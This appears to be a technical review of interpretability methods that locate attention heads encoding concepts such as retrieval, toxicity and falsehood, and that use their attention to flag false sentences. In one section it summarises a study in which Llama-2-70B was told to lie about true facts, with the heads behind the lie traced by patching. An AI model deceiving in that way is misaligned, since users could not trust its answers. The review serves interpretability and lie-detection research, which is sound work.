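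The classifier only shows which outputs help predict the label, so Ma and colleagues also ran a causal test. They shrank the outputs of the selected heads to a thousandth of their normal size and counted how many answers stayed close to the original in wording or meaning. In Llama-3.1-8B, 8 percent of the answers to retrieval questions stayed close when they shrank the outputs of the retrieval heads, compared with 85 percent when they shrank those of random heads. Most results across the six models showed the same pattern. One exception was arithmetic in Llama-3.2-3B, where 80 percent of the answers stayed close with the arithmetic heads suppressed, compared with 70 percent with random heads suppressed.

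The heads were also less specialised than their labels suggest. In Llama-3.1-8B, suppressing the retrieval heads left 33 percent of the answers to knowledge-recall questions intact, while suppressing the recall heads left 38 percent. Comparing a group of heads with random heads can show that the group matters, but showing that it specialises in one concept requires comparing it with heads selected for other concepts.

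### Matching a head's output to words

A researcher does not need to label texts if the concept has a recognisable vocabulary. A language model ends with an unembedding matrix, a table with one vector for each token it can produce. The dot product of the final residual-stream vector and a token's vector gives that token's logit. A head whose output points in the same direction as the vector for "France" therefore makes the model more likely to produce "France", unless later layers interfere.

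*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to find heads that write about a concept. The researcher supplies a set of texts and a list of words, such as the names of countries. For each head, the method averages the outputs over the tokens of each text and approximates these averages with the vectors of the listed words. It first picks the word whose vector best matches the averages across all the texts. It then calculates how much of that vector each average contains, subtracts that amount, and picks the word that best matches what is left. After each new word, it recalculates the amounts of all the words chosen so far. The researchers typically repeat this 50 times and score the head by the share of the variance in its averaged outputs that the chosen words explain.

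Suppose a head writes (3, 1) on one text and (4, 2) on another, and the list has a single word, with the vector (1, 0). The word can reproduce the 3 and the 4 but not the 1 or the 2. If we measure variance by adding up squares, the word explains 25 out of 30, or 83 percent. For a head that writes (1, 3) and (2, 4), it would explain 17 percent.

Running the same procedure on the model's entire vocabulary can also show the subject of a head's output. In Mistral-7B, a small model, the top words for one head on a set of trivia questions were "COVID", "Soviet", "Obama", "Biden" and "Clinton". Another head's top words were all months.

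To test the selected heads, Basile and colleagues reversed the sign of their outputs, so that heads that had made a word more likely now made it less likely. Reversing eight heads selected with country names, 0.8 percent of the total, noticeably damaged Mistral's answers to trivia questions about countries. Its other answers deteriorated more slowly, and reversing random heads had little effect. The researchers also tried a simpler method, which ranks heads by the average logit they give to country names. Reversing the top-ranked heads damaged both kinds of answer about equally, so rebuilding the outputs from words found more specialised heads than averaging logits did.

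One test on toxic language used a list of offensive words from the model's own responses. Reversing 32 heads cut the number of toxic responses by 34 percent on one set of prompts and 51 percent on another, compared with 29 and 32 percent for the simpler method. With only eight heads, the simpler method did slightly better on the second set.

These tests concern what the model writes, so they don't establish that a head responds to a concept in text the model reads. A head that makes offensive words more likely may not attend to offensive words in a passage. The method also depends on the word list, and Basile and colleagues warn that an incomplete or noisy list can lead to the wrong heads. This is a bigger problem for concepts without a distinctive vocabulary. Negative opinions tend to use recognisable words, but a false sentence about an astronomer can contain the same kinds of words as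 a true one.

### Matching a head's output to a concept vector

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, replace the word list with a single vector that represents the concept. One way to get this vector is to average the residual stream over texts that have the property and subtract the average over texts that do not:

v = mean(r over texts with the concept) − mean(r over texts without it)

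Another is to take it from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal vectors down into a large set of directions, many of which people can interpret. Their method, Scalable Attention Module Discovery (SAMD), then scores each head by the average cosine similarity between its output *a* and the concept vector, over texts that contain the concept:

score = mean of (a · v) / (|a| |v|)

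Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The method needs one run of the model per text and no further training once the vector is available.

Su and colleagues tried this on the concept "French" in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 208 heads. They took the concept vector from a sparse autoencoder and used about 100 texts that strongly activated it. Five heads stood out from the rest, all in the later layers. This fits earlier findings that multilingual models do much of their processing in something close to English and switch to the output language near the end. The selected heads were in much the same places before and after the training that turns the base model into a chat assistant. If this holds for other concepts, users might not have to repeat the search after every model update.

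The score has two weaknesses as a way of finding detectors. It averages only over texts that contain the concept, so a head that writes the same vector for every text can score highly. Checking the selected heads on texts without the concept would expose this. Cosine similarity also ignores the length of the output. If the concept vector is (1, 0), a head that writes (0.01, 0) gets a higher score than one that writes (10, 1), although the second contributes a thousand times as much in the concept's direction.

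### Scoring what a head contributes to the answer

Methods that rely on attention can miss heads that read one thing and write another. The problem is clearest in research on retrieval heads, which find information in a long text. The usual test hides a sentence, called the needle, in a long document and asks the model a question about that sentence. An earlier scoring method credits a head when the token it attends to most is in the needle and is also the next token the model produces. This works when the model copies its answer word for word, but Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) point out in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* that it fails when the model has to work out the answer from the needle's meaning. When they switched from literal questions to ones that require this, the top head's average score fell from 0.97 to 0.03.

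In their illustration, the correct answer is the name "Yuki", and two heads attend to the words "Eiffel Tower" in the needle. The first gives those words an attention weight of 0.30 but does not make "Yuki" more likely. The second gives them a weight of 0.08 and adds 1.3 to the logit of "Yuki". Ranking by attention places the first head above the second, even though only the second helps produce the answer.

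Logit-Contribution Scoring (LOCOS) combines attention and output. For each token *j* that a head reads, it computes how much the head's reading of that token adds to the logit of the correct answer:

φⱼ = aⱼ (xⱼ W_V W_O) · u

As before, aⱼ is the attention weight and xⱼ W_V W_O is the vector that the token would contribute. The new element is u, the unembedding vector of the correct answer. The method adds up φ over the needle and subtracts what a stretch of the same length contributes on average in the rest of the text:

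score = Σ φⱼ (in the needle) − n / (N − n) · Σ φⱼ (elsewhere)

where n is the length of the needle and N that of the whole text. In a worked example with made-up but typical numbers, Gema and colleagues take a needle of 12 tokens in a text of 3,000. The needle adds 4.7 to the answer's logit. The other 2,988 tokens add 58.3 in total, which comes to 0.23 for every 12 tokens, so the score is about 4.5. The subtraction removes heads that favour the answer regardless of what they read, for example because it is a common word. The method then averages the score over many questions that the model answered correctly, with one run of the model per question.

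Gema and colleagues ablated the selected heads in six models by replacing their queries with an average query, which stops their attention from depending on the question. They scored each model's answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the correct answers. Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 before ablation. Ablating the top five LOCOS heads reduced this to 0.321, and ablating 50 reduced it to 0.000. Ablating 50 heads chosen by the earlier token-matching method reduced it only to 0.292, and ablating random heads never brought it below 0.358. The score fell close to zero in four of the other models and to 0.077 in Qwen3-32B. The models could still do arithmetic and recall facts from training, so the ablation had not caused a general failure.

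The method could be circular because it selects heads that raise the answer's logit, and removing such heads might lower that logit even if they have nothing to do with retrieval. To check this, the researchers ablated the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which also contribute strongly to the answer but mostly from text outside the needle, and found that the model's answers hardly changed.

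It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from scoring the output. Gema and colleagues also ranked heads by attention alone, comparing the needle with the rest of the text in the same way but without requiring the attended token to match the answer. On Qwen3-8B, ablating 50 of these heads lowered the score to 0.148, about halfway between the results for token matching and LOCOS. Attention alone did about as well as LOCOS in two models and better in Gemma-3-27B, where ablating 20 heads left a score of 0.118, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS. But it did much worse in others, including Qwen3-32B, which still scored 0.346 without its top 50 heads. The FilterScore resembles this attention-only ranking because it does not require a literal match either. The results suggest that attention scores can find useful heads, though less reliably than a score that includes the output.

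LOCOS counts only what a head adds directly to the answer's logit and ignores anything that later layers do with the head's output. This may favour late layers, and in the Qwen3 models the top-scoring heads were all in the last quarter of the layers. LOCOS might underrate filter heads, which are mostly in the middle layers of Llama-70B, because the model still has to turn their selection into an answer. Gema and colleagues found that activation patching also favoured the upper layers in two models, which suggests that the formula is not the only reason the top-scoring heads are late. But the two methods agreed on only two of their top ten heads in one of these models and three in the other. The researchers therefore recommend treating the LOCOS heads as a group that matters together, rather than as heads that each matter alone.

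Using LOCOS for a concept such as falsehood would require passages with the false sentence marked and a word, such as "false", to stand for the answer. The choice of word would partly determine which heads are selected. The score can also miss heads when other parts of the text relate to the answer, because contributions from those parts count against the needle. A passage with several false statements could give misleading results if only one of them is marked.

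The table compares what each method requires and what it measures. A causal score comes from intervening in the model, while the other scores need a separate test to show that the selected heads matter.

| Method | Source | Labels needed | Reading of the head | Is the evidence causal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FilterScore | Sen Sharma and colleagues | The matching item in each list | Attention pattern | No |
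| Patching single heads | Sen Sharma and colleagues | The target item in pairs of prompts | Query state | Yes, for each head alone |
| Learned mask | Sen Sharma and colleagues | The target item in pairs of prompts | Query states of all heads | Yes, for the group |
| Probe on each head | Chi and colleagues | A label or grade for each text | Head output | No |
| Joint classifier | Ma and colleagues | A label for each question | Outputs of all heads | Only through a later test that suppresses the heads |
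| Matching to words | Basile and colleagues | A list of words for the concept | Head output | Only through a later test that reverses the outputs |
| Matching to a concept vector | Su and colleagues | Texts with the concept, and a vector for it | Direction of the head output | Only through a later test that rescales the outputs |
| LOCOS | Gema and colleagues | The correct answer and the location of the needle | Attention and output together | Only through a later ablation |

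## How is a head's attention turned into a verdict on a passage?

After finding the right heads, one still has to turn their attention weights into an answer such as "the third sentence is false". On the website for the filter-head paper, Sen Sharma and colleagues describe splitting a passage into lines, appending the question "Which of the above statements are false?" followed by "Answer:", and running the model once. They then record where the filter heads attend from the last token and show the result as shaded text, without a threshold or a score for each sentence.

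The most similar method that has been tested is a reranker, which sorts the documents a search engine has found by relevance. *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers* (Chen, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su, 2024) builds one by giving a model all the documents, followed by the query, and adding up the attention each document receives. The paper's results show which details of the scoring matter, but they don't measure how well heads detect false statements.

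### From weights to a flagged sentence

To score a sentence, the analyst adds up the weights on its tokens, as in the FilterScore, and averages over the chosen heads:

score of sentence i = (1 / |H|) · Σₕ Σₜ aₕₜ

Here H is the set of chosen heads, t runs over the tokens of the sentence, and aₕₜ is head h's attention weight from the last token of the prompt to token t. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) uses a similar sum to score documents. The detector divides each sentence's score by the total for all sentences, so that the normalised scores sum to one, and flags any sentence whose normalised score exceeds the threshold.

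An analyst should average attention across heads before normalising it. Suppose one head puts 0.40 of its attention on the third sentence and 0.10 on the other sentences combined, while a second head puts 0.02 on the first sentence and the rest on a sink. Averaging first gives the third sentence 77 percent of the attention on the passage. If the analyst normalises each head first, the second head's 0.02 becomes 100 percent, and the first sentence ends up with an average of at least 50 percent, compared with 40 percent for the third. *Counting on Thinking* (2026), a study of how models attend to letters in a game, averages first when it compares letters. It also uses only a small set of heads, chosen on separate data, because averaging over every head would mix in attention that serves other purposes.

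In an invented example, a passage has five sentences, and the third is false. The chosen heads put 0.50 of their attention on the first token of the prompt, which acts as the sink, and 0.03, 0.04, 0.36, 0.04 and 0.03 on the sentences. Real heads would also put some on the question. The normalised scores are 0.06, 0.08, 0.72, 0.08 and 0.06, so a threshold of 0.5 flags only the third sentence.

### Several matches, or none

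This detector fails on slightly harder passages. The table compares the first example with four others, which are also invented.

| Sentences that match | Weight on the first token | Weights on the five sentences | Normalised scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| The third | 0.50 | 0.03, 0.04, 0.36, 0.04, 0.03 | 0.06, 0.08, 0.72, 0.08, 0.06 |
| The second and third | 0.50 | 0.03, 0.22, 0.19, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.06, 0.44, 0.38, 0.06, 0.06 |
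| All five | 0.50 | 0.10 each | 0.20 each |
| None | 0.90 | 0.02 each | 0.20 each |
| None, with a stray peak | 0.90 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.06, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.60, 0.10, 0.10 |

When two sentences match, they split the attention and neither reaches the 0.5 threshold, no matter how good the heads are. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 catches both, but it would still miss every sentence in a passage where all five match.

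The normalised scores are the same whether every sentence matches or none does. The two cases differ only in the total attention on the sentences (0.50 against 0.10), which normalising discards. Normalising can also create a false alarm. In the last row, one sentence gets a negligible weight of 0.06, but this is 60 percent of the passage's total attention.

Attention weights that sum to one are better for locating a concept than for detecting whether it is present, because they rank the sentences in a passage but do not show whether any of them matches. A user who wants to do both should therefore keep the total before normalisation as a separate score, and look for the best sentence only if that total is high enough.

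### Attention sinks as a sign of absence

The total is informative only if the heads move their attention to a sink when nothing matches. Sinks are common. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites Qiu and colleagues, who measured a 15-billion-parameter model that sent 46.7 percent of its attention to the first token on average, and 83 percent in one layer. The first token is a natural place for a sink because, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains, the mask lets every later token attend to it but lets it attend only to itself.

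Ran-Milo (2026) proves in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that some tasks require a sink. In his task, one token in a sequence carries a trigger. The model must output the average of the tokens so far at that token, and zero at every other token. Since the attention weights sum to one, a head can output zero only by reading tokens that contribute nothing. But if ordinary tokens contributed nothing, the head could not average them when the trigger appeared. So the head must attend to the first token, which has no content in this task. A one-layer model that solves the task almost perfectly must put nearly all its attention there at every position without a trigger. For deeper models, the proof guarantees only that this happens in at least one layer and at one position.

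Ran-Milo also shows that the softmax causes the sink. If a model instead sets negative scores to zero and does not force the weights to sum to one, it can solve the task without a sink. The small models he trained behaved as the proofs predict.

Some heads in real models seem to work this way. Ran-Milo reproduces Barbero and colleagues' example of a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. Another example, from Guo and colleagues, is a head in Llama-2-7B that behaves much like a presence detector for computer code. It attends to many tokens when the input is code but almost only to the first token when the input is a Wikipedia article.

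It is less certain that filter heads do the same. In Ran-Milo's task, the trigger is at the token from which the head reads, but a filter head always starts its search at the colon after "Answer", whether or not there is a match to find. Ran-Milo expects his argument to extend to heads that look for a marked token earlier in the text, but he leaves the full proof to future work. The ablations of filter heads also give reason for doubt, because removing the heads barely reduced the model's ability to detect whether a list contained a match.

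Even where a sink exists, its weight is a rough measure of absence. Going by Qiu and colleagues' average, a weight of about 0.5 on the first token can be ordinary, so it does not by itself mean that nothing matched. Sinks also vary between heads. *Surgery* (2026) reports that in Llama-3-8B, the first head of layer 32 has a strong sink and the first head of layer 1 a weak one, and that any token can in principle be a sink. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, mentions recent evidence that the sink carries general information about the input. If so, a head might attend to it even when the passage contains a match. Ran-Milo notes that sinks do not appear in models with gated attention, a variant of the usual design, so a detector that relies on the sink would not work there.

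### Scores before the softmax

One remedy is to use the query-key scores, because a high score for one option does not lower the score of another. *Listening to the Wise Few* (Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2024) did this for multiple-choice questions. It scored each option by taking the dot product of the query state at the last token and the key state at the end of the option's line. It also removed the model's position encoding, which rotates queries and keys according to their position in the text. Each option's score then depends on how well its key matches the query.

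However, Tulchinskii and colleagues always choose the option with the highest score, so their method never reports that nothing fits. To do that, it would need a threshold that means the same thing in different passages, and raw scores have no fixed zero. The sink can provide one. The softmax divides every weight in a passage by the same total, so this total cancels when we divide one weight by another:

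aₜ / a_sink = e^(sₜ − s_sink)

where s is the score that goes into the softmax. The ratio for one sentence does not change when other sentences also match. In the invented passages, every matching sentence has a ratio of at least 0.20, and every other sentence has 0.08 or less. A threshold of 0.1 would therefore classify all 25 sentences correctly, including the stray peak. The numbers were chosen for illustration, so this shows only that the arithmetic allows it. Real heads would need a test, and the analyst would have to compute the ratio for each head separately because the cancellation does not survive averaging.

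### A "none of these" option

Another remedy is to add a line such as "None of the above statements is false" after the passage, so the heads have something to select when no sentence matches. The analyst would then check whether this line gets more attention than any sentence in the passage.

Language models are poor at choosing options like "none of the above" in their written answers. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), average accuracy was 0.738 on ordinary multiple-choice questions and 0.350 when "none of the above" was the right answer. *None of the Others* (2025) found that some models did worse than random guessing when a similar option replaced the correct one. Those models are now old, but newer models still have the problem. In *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026), a study of questions about videos, Qwen3-VL-8B chose "none of the above" only about 25 percent of the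 time when the correct answer was missing. Moving the option within the list made little difference, and models were almost as confident in the wrong answer as they would have been in the right one.

The option's wording also matters. *SATA-BENCH* (2025) used such an option to tell a model when to stop selecting answers, and found that "none of the above" worked better than "I don't know", which led the models to select too many.

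These studies measured what models write, and attention could be more reliable. Tulchinskii and colleagues added both kinds of option to their questions, but neither was ever the correct answer, so they tested only whether the options distract a head, not whether a head can select them when it should. Prompt order can also be a problem. If the question comes last, the model processes "none of the above" before the question, so the key state for that line cannot show whether anything matches unless the line itself names the concept.

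### Calibration

A third remedy is to measure how much attention each sentence gets when there is nothing to look for. Chen and colleagues run the model a second time with "N/A" in place of the query and subtract the resulting weights from the original ones, token by token. They then discard tokens with unusually negative results and add up the rest. With Llama-3.1-8B, this calibration raised the average ranking score on two search tests from 50.0 to 57.1 out of 100. It removed a bias, visible in the "N/A" run, towards documents at the beginning and end of the prompt and towards titles, names and punctuation.

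Karypis, Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues (2026), in *How Calibration Content Shapes Attention-Based Reranking*, found that the subtraction can also remove attention that helps identify relevant documents. Their searches included a long description of the user, which helped determine which documents were relevant. When this description stayed in the "N/A" run, the model still attended to those documents, and the subtraction cancelled that attention. In Google's Gemma-3-4B, ranking quality on a scale from 0 to 1 fell from 0.578 without the subtraction to 0.275 with it. Removing the description from the "N/A" run raised it to 0.825.

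A concept detector could fail in the same way. If the neutral question contains the word "false", the heads may still attend to false sentences, and the subtraction will remove that signal. The neutral question should therefore not mention the concept at all.

Using only a few well-chosen heads makes the results less sensitive to some details of the setup. In one test of Qwen3-4B, quality with all heads was 0.809 or 0.293, depending on whether the "N/A" run included a short instruction shared by all the searches. With the eight heads that attended most to relevant documents, it was 0.825 or 0.824. But even with selected heads, the long descriptions still greatly reduced quality when they stayed in the "N/A" run.

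Subtraction corrects the scores, but the user still needs a threshold and can set one by running the detector on passages known to lack the concept. If only 10 of 200 such passages have a total above 0.25, a threshold of 0.25 should give false alarms on about 5 percent of similar passages. This method does not depend on the sink having any particular meaning. It will also reveal whether the total is useless, because passages with the concept will then score no higher than those without it. The two sets of passages must be alike in length and subject. For a first attempt, this method seems the most dependable of these remedies, and a "none of these" line is the least promising.

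### Sentence length, position and the choice of token

Adding up the weights on a sentence's tokens favours long sentences. If each token has a background weight of 0.002, the total is 0.02 for a sentence of 10 tokens and 0.06 for one of 30, even if neither matches anything. Chen and colleagues argue that their sum avoids this bias because the weights from each query token sum to one. That limits the total over all the documents, but a long document can still get a larger share of it. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* treats length as one of the biases that calibration has to reduce.

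Averaging over the tokens causes the opposite problem. In Sen Sharma and colleagues' examples, the heads attend to the last token of a false sentence, where the model has first processed the whole sentence. A weight of 0.30 on that token averages to 0.03 over a 10-token sentence and 0.01 over a 30-token one. Using only the weight on each sentence's last token avoids both problems. Tulchinskii and colleagues also got the best results from the end-of-line token after each option, although the option's letter also worked in some models. Since Chen and colleagues found that punctuation attracts attention anyway, a detector that relies on full stops especially needs calibration.

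The effect of position is harder to correct. Karypis and colleagues shuffled the documents in a prompt and measured how well the new scores agreed with the old ones, where 1 is perfect agreement. For Llama-3.1-8B on a set of scientific claims, calibration raised agreement from 0.25 to 0.43, so order still mattered a great deal. A search system can shuffle its documents several times and average the scores, but this often doesn't work for sentences in a passage, because a sentence that begins with "He" may lose its meaning when it moves.

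The analyst also has to choose which query tokens to read attention from. Chen and colleagues averaged the attention from every token of the query, and their ranking score fell from 57.1 to 46.3 when they used only the last one. Averaging may not help with filter heads, because they were selected for what they do at the last token, whereas Chen and colleagues used all the heads in the model. Also, in the question "Which of the above statements are false?", the tokens before "false" cannot yet encode the concept.

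The question should come after the text. Filter heads can do the matching only in that order, and rerankers use the same order because of the causal mask, as *HeadRank* (2026) explains. Karypis and colleagues measured the effect by moving instructions from before the documents to after them. This improved ranking quality by as much as 0.534 when each search had its own instruction, but made little difference for most short instructions shared across searches.

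### Access and running costs

Reading a model's attention requires access to its internals, which in practice means its weights must be public. Chen and colleagues point out that companies with private models could offer the same scores. Sen Sharma and colleagues ran their experiments on graphics cards with 48 or 80 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes, which is too much for one of these cards, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which also has filter heads, fits on one.

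Even when a model is public, the software that runs it may not provide its attention weights. Fast attention kernels, the low-level programs that compute attention, save time and memory by processing the text in blocks without storing the full table of weights. In 2024, Chen and colleagues noted that vLLM, a popular system for running models quickly, had no way to return attention weights, so they used a slower library.

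A detector needs only a small part of the full table. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the weights from every token to every other in all of Llama-70B's roughly 5,000 heads come to about 5 billion numbers, or 10 gigabytes, while the weights from the last token in 79 heads come to 79,000. A program could run the fast kernel as usual, save these heads' query states at the last token and their key states for the whole prompt, and calculate the weights it needs from those.

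How efficient these rerankers are depends on what they are compared with. A language model processes a whole prompt in one pass but generates its answer one token at a time, with another pass for each. Karypis and colleagues compared their reranker with one that generates its ranking as text. For 100 documents, theirs needed three passes over the prompt and generated no text, while the other needed nine passes and about 900 generation steps, or roughly ten times as much computation. Chen and colleagues' reranker was more than twice as fast as one that generates text, even though it ran on a slower library.

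Using attention saves much less time when the user wants only a "yes" or "no". The pass that produces the attention weights also produces the next-token probabilities, so the user can read the model's own answer from them without extra computation. Attention saves more time when the model would otherwise have to write an explanation or a list of the false sentences.

Checking a passage for several concepts takes little extra computation because the passage comes before the question in the prompt. The model can store its key states and the other results it needs from the passage, then process only a new question for each concept. Chen and colleagues report that, for this reason, their "N/A" run added about 30 percent to the computation instead of doubling it. A detector might also stop before the last layer. The ten filter heads with the largest individual effects in Llama-70B are all at or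 before layer 42 of 80, so a detector using only those heads could skip almost half the model, though nobody has shown that ten heads are enough.

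## Can heads pick out false statements in a passage?

A user who wants to find the false statements in a passage first has to decide what "false" means. Studies of truth in language models use the word for at least four things: a statement that is false in the world, one that the model takes to be false, one that a supplied document does not support, and a lie told by the model.

Suppose a company made a profit of 6 million dollars last year, but its annual report gives the figure as 5 million. The sentence "The company made 5 million dollars" is false, but the report supports it, so a tool that checks summaries against the report should accept it. A model that has never come across the company has no basis for judging whether the sentence is true. If a model has stored the correct figure but writes "5 million" because someone told it to mislead investors, it is lying.

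An attention head reads only the model's internal vectors, so it can find factually false statements only where the model's knowledge is correct.

### The Carl Sagan and *E.T.* passages

Sen Sharma and colleagues tested filter heads on two short passages that mixed true and false statements. They put the question "Which of the above statements are false?" after each passage and plotted the combined attention of the same 79 heads in Llama-70B. They had found these heads using questions about objects, none of which involved the truth of a sentence.

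The first passage has five sentences about the astronomer Carl Sagan. Four are true, and one falsely says he won the 1978 Pulitzer Prize for a book called *The God Delusion*. The second passage has eight sentences about the film *E.T.*, two of which are false. One calls the film a classic romantic comedy, and the other names Christopher Nolan as its director. In both passages, the heads attended mainly to the last tokens of the false sentences.

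The sentence about Sagan gets only the book wrong. He did win a Pulitzer in 1978, but for *The Dragons of Eden*, not *The God Delusion*. The heads could not have found this sentence from its general subject, which fits the rest of the passage. But the error is easy for a large model to spot, because *The God Delusion* is a famous book by Richard Dawkins that came out in 2006, ten years after Sagan died. It would be harder to spot if the sentence named *The Cosmic Connection*, which Sagan did write. The errors about *E.T.*, which Steven Spielberg directed, are just as obvious.

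Sen Sharma and colleagues give no error rate, and two passages are too few to estimate one. Suppose the heads found all three false sentences and flagged none of the ten true ones. Heads that find only 37 percent of false sentences would still find all three about one time in 20, and heads that wrongly flag a quarter of true sentences would still flag none of the ten about one time in 18. These calculations also assume that the passages are a random sample, but the researchers chose them to illustrate the method. The claim on the project's website that the heads "consistently zero in" on false statements is therefore based on examples rather than a measured error rate.

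It is also possible that the heads respond to odd details rather than false ones. A romantic comedy is out of place in a description of *E.T.*, as is *The God Delusion* in a biography of Sagan, so heads that pick out odd details would give the same plots. One test would be to add a true but surprising sentence, such as one saying that Sagan helped to send a recording of whale song into space. Another would be to keep the passage and ask which statements are true. The attention should then move to the other sentences.

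### Is the truth of a sentence available at the full stop?

Because the question comes after the passage, a filter head can find a false sentence only if the vector at the end of that sentence already contains information about whether the sentence is true.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) provide evidence that models often represent whether a statement is true even when they aren't asked. They gave four models single statements with no question and trained a linear probe on each layer's residual stream at the full stop. The models included Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which both have filter heads. The labels recorded whether a statement was true in the world, though most of the facts were simple enough that the models probably knew them.

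In Llama-3.1-8B, from the early or middle layers onwards, the probes almost perfectly separated true from false statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". They did equally well on negated statements and on sentences that joined two facts with "and", provided they had been trained on statements of the same kind. The result for joined facts suggests that probes could also work on cases like the Sagan sentence, where one part is false and the rest is true.

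The probes did worse when the model had to count or calculate. One task listed five cities and stated how many were in a given country. The probe trained on this task had an AUROC of 0.82 at layer 25 of 32. For arithmetic, information about correctness appeared in much later layers than for simple facts, and it was weak for sums with three operations. Filter heads are mostly in the middle layers, so they may read a sentence such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 49" before the model has stored useful information about whether it is correct.

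An instruction at the start of the prompt can also change how the model represents truth. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple statement, the probes trained with the question pointed in almost entirely different directions from those trained without it. Reading the vector at a different token, the colon after "Answer", might have caused part of the change, but a control with a full stop in place of the colon gave consistent results. The change in direction is another reason to put the question after the passage.

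Poulis and colleagues cite work by Schouten and colleagues, who found that adding a premise before a statement can change a probe's output for that statement. One error in a passage might therefore change how the model represents the sentences that follow. Neither the experiments with probes on single statements nor those with the two filter-head passages test this.

### Probes on the outputs of single heads

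Probes on the residual stream show what information a head could use, but not which heads carry it. Per-head probes address that question.

In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), the method for more truthful answers mentioned earlier, Kenneth Li and colleagues used question-and-answer pairs labelled by whether the answer was true in the world. Some pairs came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. In the outputs of the selected heads, they found directions that separated true answers from false ones, and they shifted the outputs in those directions while the model wrote. The method does not require a head to attend to false text.

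Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, studied lies told by Llama-2-70B. To make sure that the model knew the facts, they kept only statements that a much smaller model judged correctly with a probability above 0.85. They told the larger model either to be honest or to lie, and asked it whether each statement was true. With the best prompts, it answered correctly more than 95 percent of the time when told to be honest and less than 5 percent when told to lie. A model that didn't know the answers would have been right about half the time.

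The researchers trained a probe on every head to predict whether the statement was true, using runs with one instruction, and tested it on runs with the other. Up to about layer 23 of 80, many probes still worked, with accuracy as high as 90 percent. In later layers, the accuracy of many probes fell, to as low as 10 percent. A probe with 10 percent accuracy is still useful, because reversing its predictions would make 90 percent of them correct. The reversal probably happens because the early heads carry information about the statement, while many later ones carry information about the answer the model is going to give. A truth detector built from the later heads could therefore give the opposite verdict if the prompt told the model to lie.

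To see which heads affected the lie, Campbell and colleagues copied head outputs from honest runs into lying runs. Replacing all the heads in layers 19 to 23 raised accuracy from 2 to 63 percent. Using 50 science statements, they then left one head at a time out of the replacement and found 46 whose omission lowered accuracy. Replacing only these 46, or 0.9 percent of the model's heads, raised accuracy on the full set of science statements to 83 percent. With the same prompts, accuracy rose to 72 percent for statements about companies, but only to 40 percent for inventions and 46 percent for chemical elements. These heads help produce the lie, but the experiment does not show that they would respond to a false sentence written by someone else.

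*The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) trains a logistic classifier on each head's output to measure what it calls context-truthfulness, meaning whether a supplied document supports a statement. It argues that related models inherit the same truthful heads. A head that does well on this task may only be comparing an answer with the document, and need not contain any information about whether the document is right.

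Some studies look for errors in the model's own answers, which are usually mistakes rather than lies. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) compared ten correct and ten incorrect answers from Llama-3.1-8B and found a few heads that put more attention on the previous token when the answer was correct. Averaging over all the heads largely hid the difference. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) found a signal spread over many heads, and removing individual heads had little effect. The two studies measure different properties of attention, so they could both be right. Neither signal comes from attention landing on a false sentence, which is what happens in the filter-head examples.

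### No direct test on misinformation

No published study appears to have measured how well a language model's existing heads find false sentences in news articles or other misinformation. Some similar-sounding work addresses different questions. *A Hybrid Attention Framework for Fake News Detection with Large Language Models* (Xu, Xu and Wang, 2025) introduces a new attention mechanism and tests it on WELFake, a fake-news dataset. Its heat maps show what a system built for this task attends to, not what the heads of an ordinary model attend to. *Decoupling and Regulating Modality Heads for Fake News Detection under Missing Modality* (2026) covers news items that may be missing their text or image. Its "modality heads" are specialised for a type of input, not for falsehood.

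*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) is the closest available test. It compares 18 ways to check claims without looking anything up, using nine datasets where the target is whether a claim is factually false. AVeriTeC contains real claims that people have fact-checked, X-Fact contains fact-checked claims in 25 languages, and Cities contains simple statements about which country a city is in. After filtering, these three sets had 349, 1,131 and 1,496 claims. To read the internal vectors, the researchers gave the model each claim as its own reply to the prompt "Generate true statement".

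The table shows AUROC for separating false claims from true ones. All the methods except the one in the last row use Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | What it uses | Cities | AVeriTeC | X-Fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention score | Attention weights only | 0.415 | 0.594 | 0.427 |
| RAUQ | Attention from selected heads, and token probabilities | 0.570 | 0.673 | 0.609 |
| Mean token entropy | Token probabilities only | 0.568 | 0.666 | 0.611 |
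| TAD | A trained model that uses attention weights | 0.731 | 0.565 | 0.578 |
| INTRA | Attention probes trained on the middle layers | 0.990 | 0.667 | 0.571 |
| Written verdict | The model's own answer | 0.986 | 0.629 | 0.519 |
| Written verdict with web search | The model's answer after reading search results | 0.984 | 0.744 | 0.733 |
| GPT-4.1 | The written verdict of a larger model | 0.995 | 0.767 | 0.628 |

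The attention score uses the eigenvalues of the matrix of attention weights. In a model that reads from left to right, these are the weights that tokens put on themselves, so the score does not reflect which other tokens a head attends to. The score did worse than chance on two of the three datasets.

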